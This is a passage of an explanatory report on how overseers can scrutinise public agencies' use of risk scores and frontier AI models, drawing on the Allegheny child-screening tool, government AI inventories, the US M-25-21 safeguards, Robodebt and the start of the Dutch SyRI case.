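# What government risk-scoring controversies teach about overseeing agencies that adopt frontier models

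## How a risk score works and how a frontier model differs

A risk score is a number, computed from records about a person or a case, that predicts a chosen outcome. For about two decades, public agencies have sorted cases by such scores to help decide whom to investigate, pay, cut off or watch. Courts have used them in bail decisions, and child protection services use them to decide which reports of neglect warrant a visit. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using a child protection score after critics warned that it could fall disproportionately on Black families, and that California dropped a plan for a similar one partly for the same reason.

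Agencies are now adopting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for some of the same work. These models read and write text and will attempt almost any task described in writing. Overseers have a long record of risk scoring to learn from but only a short record of frontier models, so they need to know where the two technologies differ. A risk score from a Pennsylvania county is a good point of comparison because its public documentation is unusually full.

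### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour there reports a worry about a child, state staff sort the report, or referral, into one of two legal categories. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every referral that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. The county has discretion over the remaining referrals, which mostly allege neglect. It can "screen in" a referral, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or "screen out" and leave the family alone. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports 15,768 referrals in 2017, of which 11,751 were discretionary. A call screener spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical referral and recommends what to do, and a supervisor decides.

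Screeners had long been able to look up a family's history in the county's data warehouse, which links the records of many public services. They had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, and the county could not tell whether they had looked at all. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which two of those researchers had built, to weigh these records. Building and evaluating the first version cost $1,185,424.

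The screener enters the referral and clicks a button. The software then pulls records on everyone involved: the children in the household, the parents, the alleged perpetrators. The county's system draws on 21 sources, among them child protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings. Race is not an input, though the county acknowledges that some of the inputs correlate with it. Each fact gets a weight, and the software adds the weighted facts up:

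w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₆x₁₂₆

Here each x is something in the records, such as the number of days since a parent last used a mental health service, and each w is a weight that the developers estimated from past cases. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, for which the developers started with 451 variables and 32,224 past records of investigated children. They used a form of regression that drops variables that add little, which left 126 variables.

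The software converts the sum into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the records in the development data, so the score is a rank, not a percentage, and a 20 means the child's estimated risk is in the top five percent. In the county's historical records, about half of the highest-risk children went into foster care within two years if the county investigated, compared with one percent of the lowest-risk group. The developers measured accuracy using pairs of children, one whom a court later removed from home and one who stayed. Version 2 gave the removed child the higher score in about 76 percent of pairs (74 percent among Black children and 77 percent among others).

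The tool's target, meaning the recorded outcome that the score predicts, is whether a court orders the child removed from the home within two years of the referral. Version 1 also predicted whether someone would report the child again after a screen-out, and screeners saw whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the second target in 2018. High scores on it could reflect a custody dispute or repeated calls about one issue, and reporting is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

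A model's target is usually a stand-in for what the agency cares about, and the difference is easy to overlook. The county cares about serious abuse and neglect, which no database records reliably. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that such a model may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child. To check, they compared the scores with hospital records. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, which suggests that the score tracks harm, though the ratio was only 1.41 for Black children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A council member who read only that page would not learn that the model predicts a court order.

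Every child in the household gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest. If one child scores 12 and another 16, the screen shows 16, so an extra child can raise a family's number but never lower it.

What happens next depends on rules that the county wrote around the score. They set a default, the action that follows unless someone actively chooses otherwise, and they have changed over time:

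| In force from | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 (version 1) | 18 or above: "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor may override it | No rule |
| 29 November 2018 (version 2) | 18 or above, with a child aged 16 or under: the default is to screen in | 10 or below, with every child aged 12 or over: the default is to screen out |
| 26 October 2019 | No change | 12 or below, with every child aged 7 or over: the default is to screen out |

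Since 2018, when a referral in Allegheny County falls under the high-risk or low-risk protocol, the screener has seen the protocol's name instead of a numerical score. Investigators never see the score. A supervisor who wants to depart from the tool's recommendation under the high-risk protocol must justify the decision in writing. When version 2 of the model began, the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk protocol 4 percent. On 23 July 2019 the county launched a new version of the model with new weights but the same cut-offs. The dates come mainly from *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023).

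Both protocols were still in place in April 2024, when Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described the high-risk rule as applying to households with a child "younger than 16". In the earlier documents, the limit is 16 or under. Although the tool is well documented, it is unclear from the published record whether the rule covers a household whose only child is 16.

The defaults matter to an overseer at least as much as the formula. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found modest improvements after version 2 but could not cleanly separate the score's effect from that of the policies around it. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing they found in racial gaps to the high-risk default.

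### What a frontier model is, and five ways agencies use one

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the Allegheny tool as its example of a "glass-box" system. The tool learned its rules from data, but an expert can still see which variables push a score higher. A frontier model's developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions. The resulting model has billions of internal weights, and an auditor cannot inspect them to find how much a jail booking counted.

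The agency usually relies on a vendor, the company that sells or hosts the model or a product built on it, to train and run the model. The agency or the vendor writes standing instructions that set the model's task and criteria (engineers call this a system prompt). For each case, the software sends the standing instructions, followed by the file and a request, to the vendor's computers, where the model writes a reply. The same model can do a different job if the instructions are changed. Agencies use it for five broad kinds of job.

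- General office assistant. Staff at the US Department of Homeland Security may use commercial chatbots to write text in their day-to-day work, according to the page on its AI uses that DHS (2025) published.
- Summarising files. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a British pilot in which AI condensed the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims.
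- Drafting letters or decisions. The nearest documented case is more modest: Fairfax County's *Department of Family Services Uses AI to Build Human Connections* (2026) reports that AI writes notes for the county's family services staff, who first get the client's consent and then check the text.
- Sorting cases. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or ICE, runs tips from the public through a language model so that staff can find the urgent ones sooner, as the 2025 inventory entry DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* sets out.
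- Acting through software. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, its government chatbot, so that a language model can query state databases on its own to answer a citizen's question, Rystrøm and colleagues report.

These categories overlap. ICE's tool both summarizes tips and helps sort them. Its inventory entry labels it "not high-impact". According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), AI is high-impact under the federal test only if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency can argue that a summary or a sorting aid never meets this test, because an official still makes the decision. The British government makes a similar argument about its asylum summaries. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the tool as an aid to casework that cannot decide a claim.

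Lawyers have answered that argument. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, points out that the Home Office tools "create new text" for the official to consider, where an index would only point to the original. An official who reads the summary first has already taken in someone else's selection of the facts. That seems right, and it applies to any summary, including one by a tired colleague. (The opinion treats the tools as in use. Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, states that the summariser has "not yet been rolled out operationally".)

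### An invented county

Suppose a county receives 10,000 discretionary referrals a year, about 27 a day and slightly fewer than Allegheny had in 2017. Its call screeners have no risk score. They have linked records but too little time to read them, and a supervisor makes the decision based on their recommendation. The county wants to buy access to a frontier model that will read everything on file about a family and write a one-page history before the screener makes a recommendation. The model will not score the family or recommend anything.

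The county is imaginary, but real counties have adopted or explored similar tools. StateScoop reported on a Washington County that brought in software to summarise child welfare case notes, although the supplier, Augintel, uses a model trained specifically on about 120 million such notes rather than a general-purpose one. Allegheny has also been looking at the newer technology. The *2025 Allegheny County Local Government Case Competition* (2026), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports on a contest to find uses for large language models in human services, won by an entry called ChildConnectAI.

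### Five differences that matter to an overseer

A frontier model's output may have no target to check it against. Allegheny's target is imperfect, but two years after a referral, anyone with access to the records can count how many high-scoring children a court removed from home. No later event in the records shows whether a summary of a family's history was good. The Home Office had to have specialists check every summary in its pilot. They rejected 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and 23 percent of users were still not fully confident in the rest. At a 9 percent failure rate, the invented county would get 900 faulty histories a year, or about 17 a week.

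That figure is only a guide to scale. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, describes the Home Office tool as running on GPT-4, which is several generations old, and a current model may do much better. But ten years of case notes on a family are messier than one interview. The county can find out its own rate only by paying people to read whole files and compare. Sorting is easier to check, since an agency could decide in advance to record which tips turned out to be urgent and treat that as a target.

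Editing a frontier model's standing instructions can change policy overnight. When Allegheny widened its low-risk protocol, managers approved the change in late August 2019, technical staff built it into the system on 26 October, and the evaluators could later date both steps. In the invented county, by contrast, someone could add the sentence "Begin with any criminal history" at five in the afternoon, and every summary the next morning would open that way. Screeners would probably become more inclined to investigate, without anyone having voted on the change. Open Rights Group also warns that nothing guarantees an agency will not alter the instructions case by case. It gives no example of this happening, so the warning is about what the technology permits.

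One benefit of standing instructions is that they are written in ordinary language. A council member who could not interpret 126 regression weights can read a page of instructions and object to a line in it. But it takes testing to find out how faithfully the model follows each line.

Given the same records, a fixed version of the Allegheny formula returns the same score every time. Some screeners made use of this by rerunning the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved, according to the county's 2024 summary of the research. A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so two runs on one file can differ in wording and sometimes in what they mention. One run might include a grandmother who has taken the children in before, and the next might leave her out. Settings can reduce the variation, but on a vendor's shared computers they do not reliably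 remove it. If a parent complains six months later, the agency will need a stored copy of the output to show what the screener saw, because rerunning the file cannot establish it.

Human screeners are inconsistent too, and Allegheny adopted its score partly for that reason, so variation alone is not a reason to reject the model. But an overseer cannot reliably learn why the model produced an output by asking it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a model's explanation may not reflect the real basis of its output, yet can still be persuasive because it is fluent.

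Vendors of frontier models update and retire them on their own schedules, for customers of every kind, and a new model can respond differently to the same standing instructions. Risk scores also drift. Allegheny's developers had to drop most of their mental health variables from version 2 because the way the source systems classified diagnoses had changed, but the county decided when to rebuild and published what it had done. An agency using a frontier model depends for its training, data and design on a company it can neither inspect nor control, which Rystrøm and colleagues call externalisation. More than one company may be involved. FedScoop reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies technology for ICE's tip processing, and a firm that sells an agency a product may not have trained the model inside it. The Home Office has repeatedly said that its summariser "does not learn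 and change based on user interaction", a claim Open Rights Group calls unverified. Even if that is true, the tool could still change if a vendor replaced the model.

An agency can buy a frontier model for one use and then put it to many others. The Allegheny tool does one task at one point in the process, so a county that approved the purchase knew what it was approving. The invented county buys its model to summarise family histories, but within a month one supervisor may be using it to draft letters to parents. Another may ask it to rank the day's referrals from 1 to 20, which gives the county a risk score with no chosen target, no validation and no protocol. Neither supervisor needs a new contract or an engineer. This is a problem because a model's general ability can be poor evidence of its ability at a particular task. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on a general-purpose model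 without enough testing for the job, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

### Who oversees an agency, and what each can compel

Six kinds of public body can force an agency to answer for a tool. Their powers vary by country and state, but the usual pattern is this:

| Overseer | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Testimony and documents; it can also ban a use, attach conditions or refuse the money | Attention comes in bursts, often after harm |
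| Public auditor | Access to the agency's records and staff | Can publish and recommend, but rarely order a change |
| Inspector general (a watchdog attached to an agency, mainly in the US) | The agency's records and, by subpoena, documents from outside companies | Cannot order the agency to stop |
| Court | Disclosure to the parties, a fresh decision, a halt to a programme, compensation | Acts only when someone with the right to sue does so |
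| Data protection authority (in the EU, the UK and elsewhere) | Information, access to premises and systems, an end to unlawful processing | Covers personal data only; the US has no federal equivalent |
| Local council | Budget explanations and, in many places, a vote on large contracts; some US cities also require a vote before police buy surveillance technology | Often has few technical staff and no direct power over the vendor |

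With a risk score, the agency holds most of what these bodies want: the list of variables, the weights, the target, and the rules about defaults. With a frontier model, the agency holds the standing instructions, any inputs and outputs it kept, and perhaps the name of the model version. The vendor holds the rest. An auditor whose legal right of access covers only the agency may never see that material, but a federal inspector general can subpoena it, and a court can order the vendor to produce it. A council has to get its access written into the contract before it approves the funding.

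Advocates and journalists can compel very little beyond what freedom-of-information laws allow, yet much of the scrutiny of the Allegheny tool came from them. The American Civil Liberties Union audited it, and the Associated Press reviewed it alongside similar tools elsewhere and raised questions about reliability and racial disparities. They had material to examine because the county had announced the tool, published its variables and opened its data to researchers. Staff who start pasting case files into an office chatbot don't announce it, and the powers in the table are of little use when the overseer doesn't know a system is being used.

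## Finding out what an agency uses

An overseer can learn what an agency uses in two main ways. The first is to read the agency's inventory, an official list of its algorithms or AI uses, which some countries call a register. An inventory is free to read but contains only what officials chose to enter. The second is to file a records request under freedom-of-information law, which obliges the agency to hand over documents it holds unless an exemption applies. A request can produce contracts, test results and even code, but the requester must know roughly what to ask for and may wait a year or more.

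### Records requests

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 public agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, in fields such as bail, policing and child protection. Only Allegheny County supplied both its complete formula and a substantial account of how the developers had built it. Brauneis and Goodman traced the failures to three causes: agencies had never created the relevant documents, agencies had not insisted on openness when they signed contracts, and vendors claimed trade secrecy. The first is the hardest for an outsider to fix, because records laws generally cover only existing records.

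Selin and Butcher (2024) compared how 248 state agencies answered an identical request and found that the strictness of a state's disclosure law only partly explained what agencies disclosed. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered. If one agency refuses a request, the requester may therefore do better with another that uses the same product.

The experience of Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, fits that finding. Its reporters had fought for more than a year to get code and data on welfare fraud models elsewhere. In January 2023 they asked Amsterdam for the same material on a model the city was developing to select welfare applications for investigation, and the city complied at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* attributes this to the city's hard work to make the model fair and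 transparent. If agencies are most willing to share information about systems they are proud of, the systems outsiders know best will tend to be the better-run ones.

European data protection law still barred the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters designed tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only aggregate counts of right and wrong flags. The counts covered eight demographic characteristics in three datasets, before and after the city adjusted the model. The work was slow, and the reporters had to trust the city not to send false figures. They saw no sign that it had, although the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Even so, an auditor or a council could use the same arrangement wherever privacy law prevents the release of case files.

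Vendors are often less forthcoming. Researchers who studied Denmark's welfare algorithms between 2022 and 2024 approached NNIT, which develops fraud-control algorithms for the welfare system. NNIT cited confidentiality and told them nothing more about its contracts, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. In the US, a request for records about Medicare's prior-authorisation programme has gone to court.

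The most useful document to request about an agency's frontier model is its standing instructions. The agency will struggle to call them a trade secret if it wrote them itself, but if the vendor did, the trade-secret dispute over risk-scoring tools will recur. Inputs and outputs are available only if someone saved them, so an agency that keeps no logs can truthfully say it has none to disclose.

### Four official lists

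Inventories are meant to spare the public this effort. Four national schemes differ in whom they cover and what they ask:

| List | Who files | What an entry contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies, national and local; it began without a legal duty to file | Purpose, data used, human checks, risk management, impact assessments, status | Some fields are blank and some text is out of date |
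| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some other public bodies, under government policy | A short public summary, then detail on the supplier, the model, the data and the risks | Internal tools that a department judges to have no significant influence on decisions |
| Canadian federal AI register | Federal institutions, of which 42 out of more than 200 appear | Description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results, developer, vendor, personal data held | Staff training, likely errors, how officials check outputs |
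| US agency inventories | Federal agencies, every year, except the intelligence agencies; the Defense Department need not list individual uses | Use, stage of development and, for high-impact AI, compliance with safeguards | National security systems and whatever else an agency withholds |

The Dutch register held more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations by April 2026, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The interior ministry is aiming for 1,600 this year and has asked government auditors to examine how consistently organisations complete their entries.

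Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists which records the model used and which staff checked its flags, and notes that it went out of use in September 2023. The entry also states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. Those claims reflect the developers' hopes before the pilot. The city shelved the model after the pilot proved disappointing, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, omits the results. In another entry, on Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page, the city classed an algorithm for enforcing holiday-rental rules as "impactful" but left the field for an impact assessment empty.

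The British standard became compulsory for central departments in 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. A department therefore judges its own tool's influence before deciding whether to file. It could argue that the tool merely assists an official, as ministers have argued about the asylum summariser.

Canada published its register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. It counted what the structured fields contained, then coded the written descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm's role in decisions, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion left to staff.

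According to the counts, the government uses AI mostly on its own paperwork, and public servants are the intended users of 86 percent of the systems. About 21 percent use personal information, but another 24 percent, roughly 100 systems, have no stated data practices. Outside vendors built 38 percent, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems. The descriptions focus on speed and workload, with little about how staff learn to interpret an output or spot a failure. One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, uses 28 banks of personal data to rank matches and raise security flags on travellers. Readers of the register can't tell whether an officer must act on a flag or may ignore it.

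The study's counts are more reliable than its interpretation. One author did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often they agreed. They also studied only the register, so a department that omits training from its entry may still train its staff. Their most telling example is Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications. It does not appear in the register under that name, although researchers and others have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently, and a visa applicant can't tell either.

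### The American safeguards and their deadline

The US government publishes far more entries. Its consolidated list of 14 April 2026 contained 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article puts the year's growth at 105 percent, while Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) puts it at 70 percent. The two probably start from different versions of the 2024 list, since the higher figure is based on 1,757 uses and the lower one implies about 2,120. Neither figure measures how much work AI does, because one entry may be an aid for reading breast scans and another an office assistant for a whole laboratory.

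What sets the American lists apart is the set of duties that comes with one label. The duties come from memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. For each high-impact use, an agency must adopt seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model must test it by sending queries and studying the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data.
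2. Write an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor performance and harm after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate the AI.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
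7. Take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days to comply or stop using the AI. The memo also gave them several ways to avoid its requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a practice for a particular system, in writing, if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. For uses presumed high-impact under the memo, such as fraud detection in government services, an official must document that decision. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver.

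When the deadline came on 3 April 2026, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports these results:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; it has one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses; it retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
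| NASA | Reported safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory late, without risk labels |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
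| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer |

Even the best results here are self-reported, so a completed field doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. NASA's statement, for example, disagreed with its own inventory. Homeland Security had been working under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay. But agencies had known of broadly similar requirements since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued the memo that M-25-21 replaced.

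### Listing uses or listing products

The Energy Department's two entries, both from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own assistants. Relabelling them removed all seven requirements. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, so its reasons are unknown.

Neither label can be right for a product like this. An employee might use the assistant to shorten an email, then to summarise a colleague's disciplinary file for the manager deciding the case. If the agency called the whole product high-impact, it would need an appeals process for emails, but a low-impact label would exempt the disciplinary summary. M-25-21 supports listing by use, because agencies must inventory "use cases" and the high-impact test depends on what decision an output feeds into. The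 memo also counts a significant change in a tool's purpose as a modification, and an agency's impact assessment must specify when such a change requires a new assessment.

Agencies reply that most uses are trivial. Thousands of employees reword paragraphs and look up spreadsheet formulas, and listing every instance would make the few that matter hard to find. The memo gives this argument some support. It calls for precautions in proportion to risk, and its definition of an AI system, which comes from a 2022 statute, excludes everyday commercial software with AI built in, such as word processors. A word processor can now summarise a case file, so the exclusion is much wider than it probably looked in 2022.

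The reply is right that there are many trivial uses, but that does not justify listing by product. An agency can group the trivial uses and give a separate line to any use that involves an identifiable person's case. The invented county would list family histories, letters to parents and the supervisor's ranking of referrals separately, and group everything else. Some federal bodies already publish in two parts. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists individual and consolidated uses separately, as does the page for EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), which the agency was still revising in May.

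### Since the deadline

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports lending to small firms, published no inventory of its AI for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Yet it had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since at least 2021, FedScoop reported. SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven early-stage projects. Officials could not explain the missing years to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that they pointed to poor documentation and staff turnover.

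The new list was incomplete too. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general described a pilot, missing from the inventory, that aimed to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered it high-impact. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. Budget office guidance requires agencies to list pilots as well, so the pilot exemption would not excuse the omission. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included creating a process for collecting every AI use and improving how it identifies high-impact ones.

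The pilot appeared in public contracting records, which showed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January under the title "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Anyone could have found the gap by comparing the inventory with the agency's contracts, which requires no legal powers. This check works less well for a frontier model, because an agency can put the model to a new use without signing a new contract.

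Reviewers have reached opposite conclusions about Homeland Security's AI inventory. In February, the GAO found that the department's January list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. The conclusions differ partly because the reviewers were judging different things. The GAO checked for required information, and an entry can pass that check while giving little idea of how well an enforcement tool performs.

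The choice of label is also disputed. Froude (2026) objects in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department avoids the high-impact label by pointing out that a human reviews the output. Under M-25-21, human review does not settle the matter, because a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But an agency can rely on a footnote, which says that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the decision. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the federal government's personnel office took a similar position on hiring in August, advising that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. Yet pre-employment screening is on the budget office's list of presumed high-impact purposes. Agencies are relying on the phrase "a principal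 basis" more than its drafters can have intended, and an overseer should ask to see the written reasoning behind every "not high-impact" label on a tool that handles individual cases.

Waivers may also become more important. In April, reporters found only one waiver in use, at an Energy Department laboratory. Homeland Security's revised policy now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

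Some agencies publish long inventories of their AI systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs catalogue covers 367 systems, from clinical tools to benefits processing (Oliverio, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, June 2026). The Justice Department acknowledges that its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information under sharing restrictions (FedAgent, *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*).

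### What to demand for a frontier model

The existing lists were mostly designed for systems with one purpose. For a frontier model, an overseer should ask the agency for the following, and for an update whenever any of it changes:

- Every use that touches an individual's case, with the office responsible, the decision it feeds into and the reasoning behind its risk label.
- The full standing instructions for each use, with earlier versions and the name of whoever approved each change. If publication would help people cheat, the overseer can read them in confidence.
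- The exact model version, the vendor that hosts it and the dates of past changes. "Copilot" or "a large language model" is not enough.
- The data that leaves the agency. For the invented county, this means finding out whether the software sends a parent's drug treatment records, where the vendor stores them and whether it may train on them.
- The logs. The agency should state whether it keeps each input and output, for how long, and who can read them. The period should outlast the time limit for an appeal. Logs full of family histories are themselves a privacy risk, so access needs limits.
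- An estimate of unofficial use, meaning staff use of AI tools that the agency has not approved or for tasks it has not approved.

An inventory won't reveal unofficial use, because the people who compile it don't know about it. In 2024, the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, investigated a case in which a child protection worker had entered a family's details into ChatGPT while drafting a court report. The finished report played down the risk to the child. The worker's department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Many of those visits may have been harmless, and web records cannot show what anyone typed.

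An agency can produce a similar count from its own network records in an afternoon, though the count will miss use on personal phones. An anonymous staff survey can pick up some of that use if managers promise not to punish honest answers. The overseer should ask for both figures and for the tasks staff report using the tools for. If half the call screeners are pasting case notes into a chatbot because they have no time to read them, the county's screening process already includes a frontier model, even if nobody has bought one.

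## Deciding whether a model may do the task at all

Once an overseer knows what an agency wants a model to do, the next step is to ask whether the law lets the agency decide cases that way. If it does not, the decisions will be unlawful however accurate the model is. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States have each lost in court on this point, for different reasons. If the law allows the tool, the overseer still has to ask whether the model's output measures what the decision depends on.

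### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It checked for overpayments by simple division, without a risk score or machine learning. Welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. If the result was higher than the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

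Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She earns nothing while on benefit and truthfully reports that. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year (working) | Second half (on benefit) |
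|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to averaging | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | None claimed | A$225 |

Her income for the year is A$19,500, which averages A$750 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would fall by A$325, so the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$325 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$4,225 even though she owes nothing.

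Averaging is safe only when someone's pay is steady all year, and few people on benefits are in that position. People on two payments, one for unemployed adults and one for young people, made up 75 percent of those affected. Only 20 to 40 percent of recipients of these payments had any earnings while on benefit, according to an analysis of government data in The Conversation. For most of the rest, any wages in the tax records came from parts of the year when they were not claiming. To disprove a debt from 2010–11, a person also had to find payslips about five years old.

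The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or follow the law on calculating income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". The New Daily (2023) reported that witnesses described officials ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

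Published totals differ because they count different groups:

- About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age.
- The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported.
- It actually collected more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily.

In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, and the victims went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million in compensation.

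Overseers had several chances to stop the scheme sooner. Tribunals repeatedly struck down averaged debts while it was running, and several oversight agencies looked into it, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. But a tribunal that cancelled one person's debt left the formula in place for everyone else. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going until November 2019, according to the Australian financial regulator APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Federal Court ruled against the scheme that month. To look for this pattern, an overseer can ask an agency for every appeal it has lost over a tool's output, with the tribunal's reasons. Two or three losses on the same legal point are a reason to stop and get advice on the whole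 scheme.

### SyRI

Robodebt broke the law that governed it. The Dutch government had passed a law specifically for its fraud-detection system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), but a court found the law itself invalid.

SyRI gained its legal basis in 2014. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run it, and in practice they did so for a particular neighbourhood. The system linked their files under pseudonyms and gave points for each risk indicator that fitted a person or household, with more points for rarer indicators. One example given to parliament was a person with several lock-up garages who registers multiple vehicles in a short time. Analysts reviewed the cases that scored above a cut-off and could then issue a risk report, which marked someone as worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax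 fraud or breaches of labour law. The report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it existed.

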